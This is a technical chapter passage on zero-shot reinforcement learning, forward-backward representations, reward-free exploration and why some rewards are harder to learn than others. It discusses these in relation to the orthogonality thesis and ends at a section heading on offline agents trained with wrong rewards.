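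## Agents trained before the reward is known

A goal-conditioned policy accepts only the kinds of goal that its designers chose before training. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* removes this restriction. The agent trains without any reward, then receives a reward function and has to act well for it with no further training. An agent that could do this perfectly for every reward would be a complete example of goal-agnostic competence, since it would have acquired all its skill before anyone chose the goal.

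Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that with unlimited resources, a programmer could simply list every possible reward, to some level of precision, and train a policy for each. But if the reward for each square of the seven-square corridor can take ten values, the list has ten million entries. Practical methods have to exploit what different tasks have in common. For example, an agent that can get from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* can also get from *a* to *c*. Touati and colleagues also require the agent to act without planning, which rules out giving the new reward to a planner that has a model of the world.

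### Successor features

The starting point is to predict where a policy will go, separately from what those places are worth. For a fixed policy π, let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the number of visits to state *s'* that the agent should expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy on any reward is then a weighted sum of visits:

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s')$$

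*M* stays the same when the reward changes, so the agent can work out how good its old policy is for the new reward without more experience. This doesn't yet give it a better policy.

A table of *M* would be far too large for most worlds. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues published in 2017, avoid the table by describing each state with a short list of numbers, φ(s), and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

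$$r(s)=\varphi(s)\cdot w,\qquad \psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varphi(s_{t+1})\right],\qquad Q^\pi_r(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

The agent learns ψ for several policies and stores them. When it receives the weights *w* for a new reward, it chooses the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\,\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

If the stored values are exact, this new policy is at least as good as every policy in the store.

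The agent's resulting behaviour can also be better than any of its stored policies. Suppose the corridor has two features, one for arriving at each door, and the agent has stored two policies, "always left" and "always right". From the second square, the left-hand door is one step away and the right-hand door is five, so the two policies have ψ = (1, 0) and ψ = (0, 0.66) when γ is 0.9. If both doors give a reward of 1, the agent goes left from the second square and right from the sixth. It goes to the nearer door from both squares, which neither stored policy does. If the right-hand door gives a reward of 3 instead, going right from the second square is worth 1.97 and going left is worth 1, so the agent goes right.

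The same agent fails if the reward is for visiting the third square, because no weighted sum of the door features describes that reward. The choice of features therefore limits which goals the agent can pursue. Two features can be enough to cover every place an agent could be asked to reach, as an example from Touati and colleagues shows. In their example, the positions form a circle, like the hours on a clock, and the features are the sine and cosine of the agent's angle. For a goal at 3 o'clock, the weights produce an estimated reward that is highest at 3 and falls steadily in both directions, so the agent takes the shorter way round.

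Two features can't express every reward on the clock, though. If 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock have equal rewards, their contributions to the weights cancel out and *w* is zero. The agent then has nothing to guide it, even though it can reach any hour that is rewarded on its own.

In 2018, Borsa and colleagues replaced the store of policies with a single network that takes the reward weights as an input. If trained perfectly, this network would act optimally for every reward the features can express.

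### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need for someone to supply the features. Their method learns two functions together, each of which outputs a list of *d* numbers. The forward function, F(s,a,z), summarizes where the agent will go, and the backward function, B(s'), summarizes how agents get to *s'*. The two lists, multiplied together, stand for future visits:

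$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s'),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

Here ρ(s') is how often *s'* appears in the training data, and *z* is a list of *d* numbers that selects a policy. Once a reward is available, the agent computes the *z* for it by averaging over states from the training data:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

It then follows the policy for that *z*. To see why this works, put the expression for *M* into the formula for the value of a policy:

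$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s')=F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r$$

If $z = z_r$, the right-hand side is the quantity that the policy maximizes. The policy therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function. This function satisfies Bellman's optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

Training needs no rewards. The algorithm picks a random *z*, a recorded step and another recorded state *s'*, then corrects its prediction of future visits to *s'* much as Q-learning corrects its estimates of return.

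The list *z* makes it easy to change or combine goals. To reach a particular state, the agent uses that state's B as its *z*. Adding the B of a second state sends the agent to whichever of the two is nearer, and subtracting the B of a forbidden state makes it go around that state. Touati and Ollivier demonstrated this in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the game Ms. Pac-Man. A policy trained only to reach single places could not take on these combined goals afterwards. Reversing a reward only changes the sign of *z*, so this method matches run-time orthogonality even more closely than Garfinkel's minus sign in Deep Blue. With an exact representation, the agent would also be optimal for the reversed reward.

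### What a finite dimension loses

An exact representation needs a very large *d*. In Touati and Ollivier's general version, where rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, an exact solution exists in a finite world if *d* is at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 14 in the corridor. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that a smaller *d* is not enough. For a robot whose joints can take any angle, *d* would have to be infinite.

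All the agent's information about the reward has to fit in *z*. With 14 state-action pairs, a reward function consists of 14 numbers, so if *d* is only 5, many different rewards must share the same *z*. For some rewards and their opposites, *z* is zero, so the agent behaves identically for two opposite goals. Successor features have the same problem. Touati and colleagues point out that both methods are exactly optimal only for a *d*-dimensional family of rewards.

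An approximate representation can still be good. If the error in predicted visits, relative to ρ, averages at most ε, then Touati and Ollivier show that the policy's return falls short of the best by no more than

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\max|r|}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and an average error of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.3, while the largest possible return is 10. But this guarantee applies only to rewards for which the error is small. Zheng and colleagues proved that when *d* is too small, some rewards always have arbitrarily large errors in predicted value.

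A small *d* tends to preserve the broad shape of a reward and blur the details. In Touati and Ollivier's four-room maze, agents with *d* = 25 often stopped right next to the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent saw only screen images, but about 100 dimensions were enough for navigation, partly because B was trained on the character's position instead of the whole image. The agent could then handle any reward that depended on position, but its designers had again chosen the kind of goal in advance.

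### Performance on benchmark rewards

Touati and colleagues compared the forward-backward method (FB) with ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks, such as standing, running and reaching places in a maze. The agents learned from records of exploration that contained no rewards. The researchers then gave the agents 10,000 examples of states and their rewards, except in the maze, where they specified the goal directly. For comparison, they used TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a separate agent for each task on the same records with the rewards included.

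FB averaged 81% of TD3's score, and 85% on the most favourable set of records. Not knowing the reward during training therefore lowered performance on these tasks by about a fifth. The best version of successor features averaged 74%, and most other versions did well on some tasks and badly on others. In the maze, an agent that used its own coordinates as features could not learn to reach a goal, because a weighted sum of coordinates can reward it only for going as far as possible in one direction.

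These numbers are encouraging for goal-agnostic competence, but the 13 tasks, like the Atari games, are a hand-picked sample of goals, and all the environments were deterministic.

Zheng and colleagues found that FB can be unreliable even in a world with only three states and three actions. F and the policy depend on each other, so each keeps changing as the other learns. After 100,000 training steps, FB had not reached an exact solution, and its error in predicted visits had levelled off at about 0.04.

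Their alternative, one-step FB, avoids this circularity by predicting visits only for the policy that produced the recorded data. The agent then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In the three-state world, the errors fell below one in ten million. But a single improvement may not be enough. Suppose the records come from an agent that moved at random, and the shortest route to a goal runs along a cliff edge. That agent would usually fall off, so the route looks bad, and the improved agent may take a long detour that a careful agent wouldn't need.

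Zheng and colleagues tested both methods and five others on ten groups of tasks. They reported an average improvement over FB of 24% in one summary and 1.4 times in another, but the gains were very uneven. In this selection, the first three rows are returns and the last two are success rates in percent.

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
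| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |

A method that can accept any reward still seems to work better on some kinds than others. HILP, the best of the other methods on the maze and the cube, learns an explicit measure of distance to a goal, which suits tasks where the agent must reach one particular arrangement. Even so, no method moved the cube successfully in more than 30% of attempts.

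### Training on random rewards

Another approach is to train the agent on made-up rewards. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a network to summarize a reward function from examples. An encoder compresses a set of states and their rewards into a list of numbers, *z*, and a decoder predicts the rewards of other states from *z*. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains a policy on reward functions drawn at random, with *z* as an input.

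The random rewards came in three types. Some rewarded the agent for reaching one recorded state, some were random weighted sums of the numbers describing a state, and some were the outputs of small neural networks with random weights. Frans and colleagues didn't use completely random functions because they can't be compressed, which was also the problem with the coin-toss mazes. They also biased the weighted sums towards simple ones that leave out most of the state. They call the overall mixture "somewhat ad hoc".

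The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent trained on random rewards received 32 examples of each new reward, while the other two received 5,120.

| Task | Random rewards | FB | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, reaching places in a maze | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Same robot, moving in a given direction | 55 | 5 | 7 |
| Walker, moving at a given speed | 34 | 64 | 38 |
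| Cheetah, moving at a given speed | 20 | 51 | 25 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| All tasks | 57 | 24 | 18 |

None of the seven kitchen tasks, which include opening a microwave and flipping a light switch, was used as a training task. This is good evidence that practice on arbitrary rewards can build skills useful for recognizable goals, and it fits Silver and colleagues' pebble example. But FB did much better at controlling speed, so no single method was best for every reward. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because they found that earlier studies had reported inconsistent scores on the same benchmarks, so comparisons between papers also need some caution.

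### Meta Motivo and human movement

A humanoid body is much harder to control than a cheetah in a flat simulation, because most sequences of actions make it fall. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained an FB agent called Meta Motivo to control a simulated human body with 24 parts. A user can give it a movement to copy, a pose to reach or a reward to maximize.

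When plain FB is trained on a body like this, random exploration rarely produces useful experience, and with a finite *d* the training objective gives little indication of which policies are worth learning. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that such FB agents tend to collapse to a few policies that perform poorly on the tasks people care about.

Their solution was to steer training towards a large collection of recordings of human movement. The recordings show only body positions, without any actions or rewards. The method turns each recording into a *z* by averaging B over its states. A further network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the states in the recordings from those that the agent visits with the same *z*. The policy then maximizes

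$$F(s,a,z)\cdot z+\alpha\,Q(s,a,z)$$

where Q is the agent's expected future success at producing states that look human to the discriminator, and α sets how much this counts. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that Meta Motivo was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks, and better than the other unsupervised methods and a model-based one.

Meta Motivo is therefore weaker evidence for goal-agnostic competence than its range of tasks suggests. The second term favours humanlike movement whatever the user asks for, so it works against any reward whose best policy is very unlike human movement. Meta Motivo also got much of its information about which behaviours were worth learning from recordings of humans, so it wasn't trained from scratch.

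Other researchers have extended this work. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes FB-AW, which gives more weight to recorded actions that turned out better than usual, which makes training more stable on complex data. *OMG* (2026) groups Meta Motivo with BFM-Zero, another forward-backward system for humanoids, and notes that both work close to the level of individual movements. *OMG* adds a separate system that turns language or audio into motions for a robot to follow.

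### The price of covering every reward

How much more experience does an agent need if it doesn't know the reward in advance? Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for worlds with a finite number of states. Suppose there are *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps in a run, and the agent's return must come within ε of the best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of runs it needs is about

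$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for one known reward, and at least }\ \frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ for any later reward.}$$

The second is larger by a factor of *S*. In a world with a thousand states, preparing for every reward takes at least about a thousand times as much experience as preparing for one.

Jin and colleagues also gave an algorithm that comes close to this minimum. It first learns policies for reaching each state, except those that are nearly impossible to reach, which can hardly affect the return. It uses these policies to collect data and builds a model of the world, then can plan for any number of rewards without collecting more data. The amount of data it needs grows with *H*⁵, compared with *H*² for the minimum, but later algorithms reduced this.

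The extra exploration is reasonable if the agent will face many rewards. Under the basic bounds, exploring once takes fewer samples than training separately for each reward when there are more rewards than states. Covering a fixed list of rewards takes fewer still. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm whose sample requirement for *N* rewards grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so going from a thousand rewards to a million doubles that factor.

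This matters for the training reading, which depends on what "almost any goal" includes. Up to 2^1,000 goals can be specified in 1,000 bits, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 693. In a large enough world, exploring well enough for all of those goals would take far less data than exploring well enough for every possible assignment of rewards. These bounds assume that experience of one state reveals nothing about any other, so they don't predict how much data a neural network would need.

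Some methods explore by learning a set of distinct skills without any reward. They train the agent so that an observer could tell which skill it is using from the states it visits. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these methods do not learn an optimal skill for every possible reward. But the skills give the agent the best starting point for further training if an adversary will choose the reward, assuming the agent adapts to that reward in a particular way.

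### "Orthogonality is expensive"

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues more broadly in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that an agent planning with a world model and a replaceable reward is fully flexible, but needs a great deal of computing power because it has to plan at every step. DreamerV3's version of Minecraft has 25 available actions, so there are nearly ten million possible sequences of five actions.

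A model-free agent avoids this by doing most of its computation during training. Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this amortized optimization, since the training computation is spread over many later decisions, each of which takes only one pass through a network. However, the policy may perform very badly on a different reward. Many systems, including AlphaZero, combine the two approaches.

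Specialization can also affect what an agent knows. An agent that makes paperclips has to learn about metals, while an agent that calculates digits of pi could ignore them. Millidge argues that training on one reward tends to discard information irrelevant to that reward, and that the agent can't recover it when its goal changes. A fully flexible agent would have to keep whatever might matter for any possible goal. Millidge therefore expects real systems to vary between complete flexibility and complete specialization. If flexibility requires a lot of resources at high levels of ability, developers may build many specialized systems instead of one general one.

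Zero-shot methods fit this picture quite well. They avoid planning after the reward arrives, but they have to summarize the long-term results of many policies during training, and with a finite *d* they lose information about some rewards. It is harder to say how much an agent gives up by being flexible. Hafner and colleagues' work on DreamerV3 suggests that an agent can learn a great deal that isn't specific to its reward. Frans and colleagues trained agents on every combination of their three types of random reward, with the same training budget each time. The agent trained on all three had the highest total score and was competitive on every kind of task, even though it had only a third as much practice at reaching goals as the agent trained only on that. Among related rewards in small simulations, then, flexibility can reduce performance only slightly or even improve it.

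Several commenters on Millidge's post objected that the orthogonality thesis includes no claim about flexibility. One considered design-time orthogonality the core of the thesis, and had found the post very confusing until they read in a footnote that it was about run-time orthogonality. Millidge agreed to move the footnote into the main text and look for a better name, perhaps "well factoredness". Another commenter replied that the thesis is only that intelligence and goals *need not* go together, and a third thought even a very weak form of it was enough to make dangerous AI the default.

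The first two objections are right about Bostrom's thesis. Whether one agent can switch goals doesn't affect whether agents with each of those goals are possible. Millidge's argument, like Garfinkel's objection, doesn't settle the training reading, since a developer can still train a new agent for each goal. Specialization might even make each agent cheaper to train. The argument is a much better reason to doubt that a capable agent trained for one goal will be equally capable when someone gives it another.

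## Why some rewards are harder to learn than others

Even if a developer trains a new agent for every goal, some rewards take far more training to learn than others. An agent may almost never earn the reward by chance, or may have no way to tell which of its actions led to it. Its network may be badly suited to the pattern a task depends on. Some tasks have no suitable reward function, and a network that has learned one reward can be worse at learning the next.

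### A lock with a million combinations

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after the right sequence of 20 presses, and a wrong press jams it until the next attempt. An agent that presses at random will open it about once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. If the reward is 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise, the agent's return is zero until it first succeeds. Until then, Q-learning estimates that start at zero stay there, and REINFORCE leaves the policy unchanged.

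Cleverer exploration hardly helps, because an agent that never repeated a failed combination would still need about 524,000 attempts on average. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any algorithm, some task of the same size requires trying about half of all possible sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one.

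Now suppose the agent receives 1 for each correct press. The best policy is still to enter the right combination, but the agent can learn it one press at a time. If a press earns nothing, the other button must be right. An agent that uses this rule fails at most once per position, so it opens the lock by its 21st attempt at the latest, and by its 11th on average. That is nearly 100,000 times fewer attempts than before.

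*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes two roles of reward that explain the difference. Reward can define the task, and it can also leave "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Both versions of the lock define the same task, but only one leaves bread crumbs.

A simple measure of the exploration problem is the average number of attempts an untrained agent needs to get its first reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this is 1/*p*. This is crude, because the rest of the task can be very hard to learn even when the first reward comes quickly.

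### The effective horizon

Theories based on the worst case predict that agents will fail on many tasks they learn easily. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps of experience. DQN and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, each learned to play those 50 steps optimally with fewer than 1.5 million steps of experience.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gap with a deliberately simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP. It chooses its first action as follows:

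1. It tries every possible sequence of *k* actions.
2. After each sequence, it acts at random until the episode ends. It does this *m* times and averages the returns.
3. It permanently adopts the first action of the best sequence.

GORP then chooses its second action in the same way, and so on to the end. With *A* actions and episodes of *T* steps, the total experience it needs is

$$T^2A^k m = T^2A^H, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

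The *effective horizon* is the smallest *H* that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. Roughly, it is how far ahead an agent must search if it judges everything beyond that point by acting at random.

When the agent gets a reward for every correct press, *k* = 1 and *m* = 1 are enough, because a correct press leads to more reward than a wrong one whatever the agent does afterwards. The effective horizon is 1, and GORP needs 20 × 2 = 40 attempts. When the agent gets a reward only for opening the lock, the effective horizon is close to 20, because even after a correct first press, random play opens the lock only once in about 524,000 attempts.

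A third version of the lock gives no reward until the attempt ends, then gives 1 for every correct press. The agent now waits up to 20 steps for its reward, but each combination receives the same total as when the rewards came immediately, so the effective horizon is still 1. The original lock is so hard because a combination with 19 correct presses receives no more reward than one with none, not because the reward is delayed.

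To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of the states and rewards in 155 deterministic tasks from Atari, ProcGen and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. They ran PPO and DQN on each task for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy on 95 tasks and DQN on 117.

In 104 of the tasks, an agent could play perfectly by always taking the action that would turn out best if it acted at random from then on. PPO solved 77% of these tasks, compared with 29% of the others.

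Among the tasks that an algorithm solved, the effective horizon predicted well how much experience it needed. The rank correlation was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case bound. The effective horizon also predicted with 86% accuracy whether each algorithm would succeed. Always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time for PPO and 75% for DQN, so the improvement is large for PPO and smaller for DQN. Both accuracy figures are slightly inflated, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on these same tasks.

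The comparison most relevant to orthogonality keeps the environment fixed and changes the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues added shaping rewards to the MiniGrid tasks, producing 77 new versions. They then compared the change in training predicted by the effective horizon with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, so the effective horizon predicts the effect of changing the reward only roughly. For DQN, an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a certain number of steps did better, at 0.70. Three other bounds could not predict any change because they depend on the environment but not on the reward.

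The effective horizon also depends on what the agent can already do. If GORP finishes its attempts with a policy trained on human play, instead of acting at random, it may reach rewards that random play almost never would. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pre-trained policies on 82 tasks and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the effect of pre-training. How hard a reward is to learn therefore depends on the agent and the environment.

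Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a full table of the task, which is rarely available for large tasks. The measure also doesn't account for generalization between similar states.

### Nim and the parity problem

Generalization can fail even when an agent sees plenty of wins and losses. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

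The winning rule is short. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. A player who leaves an even number of 1s in every column can always win. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the columns look like this:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of 1s** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

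The first and last columns have odd totals. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes both of them even, so that is the winning move.

Neural networks often have trouble learning *parity*, which is whether a count is odd or even. A chess player who can see only half the board can still make a reasonable guess about who is ahead, but in Nim, a single hidden heap can make the rest of the board useless for judging who is winning. Training by self-play makes this worse, because the network learns to evaluate positions from who went on to win. Early in training, both players make many mistakes, so the winner often held a losing position earlier in the game.

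In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on three board sizes. Its value network predicts the result from a position, and its policy network suggests moves.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of value network | Policy network compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | Much better |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | Better, by a smaller margin |
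| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Almost the same |

The value network's accuracy is a poor measure of skill, though. Only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are losing for the player about to move, so a network that always predicted a win would also score 90%.

The program's choice of moves is better evidence. The opening position with seven heaps has three winning moves, and the program failed to settle on any of them after searching more than four million simulated lines of play. It also made mistakes on the smallest board. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The policy network gave 97.4% of its probability to taking eight, and four million simulations did not correct the mistake.

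Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to test whether parity was the problem. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables. On five heaps, the table chose the right move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the policy network. This suggests that self-play could find good moves on a small board and that the network was limiting performance. A table wouldn't work for large boards, though, because it doesn't generalize to positions it hasn't visited.

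In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy was then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. This is consistent with parity being the obstacle, but the program might have learned the strategy quickly just because "always take one" is an easy rule.

Zhou and Riis don't claim that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim. They used a small network that reads the heaps in order, although the order doesn't affect the game, and they did not test several newer versions of the algorithm. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work (Queen Mary University of London, *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws*, 2026).

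A follow-up paper, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), proves that a restricted class of shallow networks cannot play perfectly on boards of every size from the current position alone. Ordinary networks fall outside this class, so the proof alone does not explain Zhou and Riis's results. It does suggest that showing the network the previous position as well could help.

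Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which gives every binary column an even total. The opponent reduces the 5 to a 3, changing 101 to 011. Only the 4s and 2s columns change, so the player can reply without adding up the whole board, by finding a heap that gets smaller when those same two columns change. Reducing the 7 to a 1 works, since 111 becomes 001.

Riis tested the idea on 20 heaps by training networks on a million examples of correct replies. The network that saw two positions learned to reply correctly, while the one that saw a single position did badly. Riis leaves open whether networks would discover the same rule through self-play, without being shown the correct replies.

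In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu studied Chomp, a related game in which players take bites from a rectangular grid. Adding examples of perfect moves to the training helped much more than showing the network earlier positions, which did not solve the problem by itself. With these examples, the agent matched perfect play through full games on a 10 × 11 board, though not always on a 9 × 10 board.

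### Tasks that no reward can express

Every task discussed so far has a reward function that defines it correctly. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no such function if the reward must be Markov.

One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. A smaller case shows why such tasks cause trouble. An agent visits room 1 and then room 2, and presses a left or right button in each. The task is to press a *different* button in each room. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for the two buttons in room 1, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the rewards in room 2, with any discounting included. Then

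$$(x_L+y_R)+(x_R+y_L)=(x_L+y_L)+(x_R+y_R)$$

The left-hand side adds the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right-hand side adds those of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, the unacceptable ones must have it too, so no choice of four numbers can make only the acceptable policies optimal.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small world or determines that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one tended to rise as the acceptable policies became less alike. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

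These results limit the training reading less than they seem to. A developer who wants an agent that presses different buttons can reward it for pressing left in room 1 and right in room 2. The resulting agent does the task, but it now prefers one of the two ways of doing it. The developer could also include the agent's first choice in the state, then reward the agent in room 2 for pressing the button it didn't press in room 1. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples matters even less in practice because its two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out.

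*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives more serious examples. It covers tasks with several objectives, tasks where the agent should care about risk as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Most tasks in each group cannot be expressed with a single reward of the usual kind. People often have goals like these. A pilot, for example, might want to stay within reach of a runway throughout a flight, even if they never need to land on it.

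Other kinds of training signal may help. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. Skalse and Abate outline special algorithms for some of their tasks. The limits therefore apply to one common way of giving an agent a goal and don't show that an agent can't have such a goal.

### Learning one reward after another

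The order in which an agent trains on different rewards can also matter, partly because earlier training affects how it explores. Suppose an agent in the seven-square corridor has learned to step right, but picks an action at random a tenth of the time. If the reward moves to the left-hand door, the agent will at first reach it in only one run in 6,860. An untrained agent moving at random would reach it in half of its runs.

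More exploration would solve that problem, but a network can also become worse at learning from whatever experience it gets, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. One likely mechanism involves units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes a unit's input below zero for every example, small changes to its weights no longer affect the output, so the learning rule stops adjusting them. As this happens to more units, the network has fewer left to learn with.

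*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and its improved version, Rainbow, performed poorly when their tasks kept changing, and that their networks could lose the ability to learn. Replacing the standard units with ones that also respond to negative inputs reduced this loss, but did not solve the separate problem of new learning overwriting old skills.

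Supervised networks have the same weakness. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes a severe loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, over thousands of tasks based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), deep networks whose units only output weighted sums of their inputs did not lose plasticity. Those networks can learn only very simple patterns, so there may be a trade-off between learning complicated patterns and continuing to learn. Researchers still debate what causes the loss of plasticity. Explanations cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) include inactive units and the curvature of the function that training minimizes.

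Loss of plasticity can be measured by training two networks on the same new reward, one with fresh random weights and one that has already learned other rewards. If the experienced network needs more training, its earlier training has made the new reward harder to learn. Loss of plasticity is weak evidence against design-time orthogonality, because a developer can always start again with fresh weights. It matters more to someone who wants to give an agent a different goal while keeping its existing skills. Starting again also becomes less attractive as systems become more expensive to build.

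### A hard goal or a poor signal

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis allows for goals that are hard for every agent, so slow progress on such a goal is not a counterexample.

The goal of opening the lock stays the same while the amount of training needed changes by a factor of almost 100,000, so the goal alone can't determine how much training an agent needs.

This isn't a problem for the strong form, however. A locksmith who wanted only her fee, and who learned from each attempt only whether the lock had opened, would face the same million combinations. The agent struggles because it lacks information about the world, not because it wants the lock open for its own sake. Similarly, a Nim program that had the same network but valued prize money instead of winning would have just as much trouble with parity.

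Under the training reading, only the reward that requires the least training for a goal counts, so a developer can reward each correct press. But this reduces training only because someone has already searched for the combination and found it, and a developer who knows the combination could simply program the agent to enter it.

Many goals don't have this problem, because people can recognize progress without knowing how to produce it. For example, an engineer with no idea how to coordinate the joints of a walking robot can still measure how far it walks and reward it for every metre. The training reading is most plausible for goals like this, and least plausible for goals where people can check only the final result and an untrained agent almost never achieves it.

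An agent with general skills might be able to learn from a much less informative reward. It could read the lock's manual, for example, or listen for a click after each correct press. The effective horizon allows for this in principle, since a better starting policy can shorten it. The difference in difficulty between rewards could therefore shrink as agents become more capable, which would support the training reading. But even a superintelligence would have to guess the combination if nothing in the world revealed it.

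### Which goals are easier to train

Some goals are easier to learn than others, most clearly those with *dense* rewards, which give credit for partial progress. This advantage depends on the signal that developers can supply, so a goal may become easier to learn when somebody finds a better way to measure progress towards it.

The case that *short-term* goals are easier to learn is weaker. The lock that rewarded correct presses at the end of each attempt was as easy for GORP as the one that rewarded them immediately. Delay usually slows learning somewhat, because luck on other actions obscures the effect of each one. If a wrong press did not jam the lock, and the agent learned only its total number of correct presses, GORP would need several hundred attempts instead of 40, which is still far fewer than a million. Delay could slow learning much more over thousands of steps, or in a world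 where chance affects the results. Laidlaw and colleagues' evidence covers neither case, since their tasks are deterministic and last at most 200 steps.

Simple goals are easier to learn only if they are simple for the network. In the coin-toss mazes, patternless rewards took far more memory than regular ones, which fits the usual idea of simplicity. But "take the last counter" is also a very simple goal, and the rule for achieving it fits in two sentences, yet the program failed on seven heaps because its network handled the kind of pattern in that rule poorly.

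These advantages could affect which goals real systems end up with. A company with a limited budget may train on a quantity it can measure every day, such as clicks, instead of one that takes years to observe, such as whether its customers are better off. This would favor measurable goals, which are not always good ones. The effective horizon and the other measures of difficulty do not depend on whether a goal is worth achieving.

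## Wrong rewards with recorded behaviour

A reward can also have very little effect on what an agent learns. The clearest examples come from offline agents, which learn only from recorded behaviour. Researchers have replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers or the opposite of the true reward, and the agents have often learned the original task anyway.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this by training about 16,000 agents. They relabelled the rewards in each dataset in three ways. The *zero* reward was 0 everywhere, the *random* reward was a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the *negative* reward was the true reward with its sign flipped. They then scored the trained agents on the true reward.

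### Hopping despite a penalty for hopping

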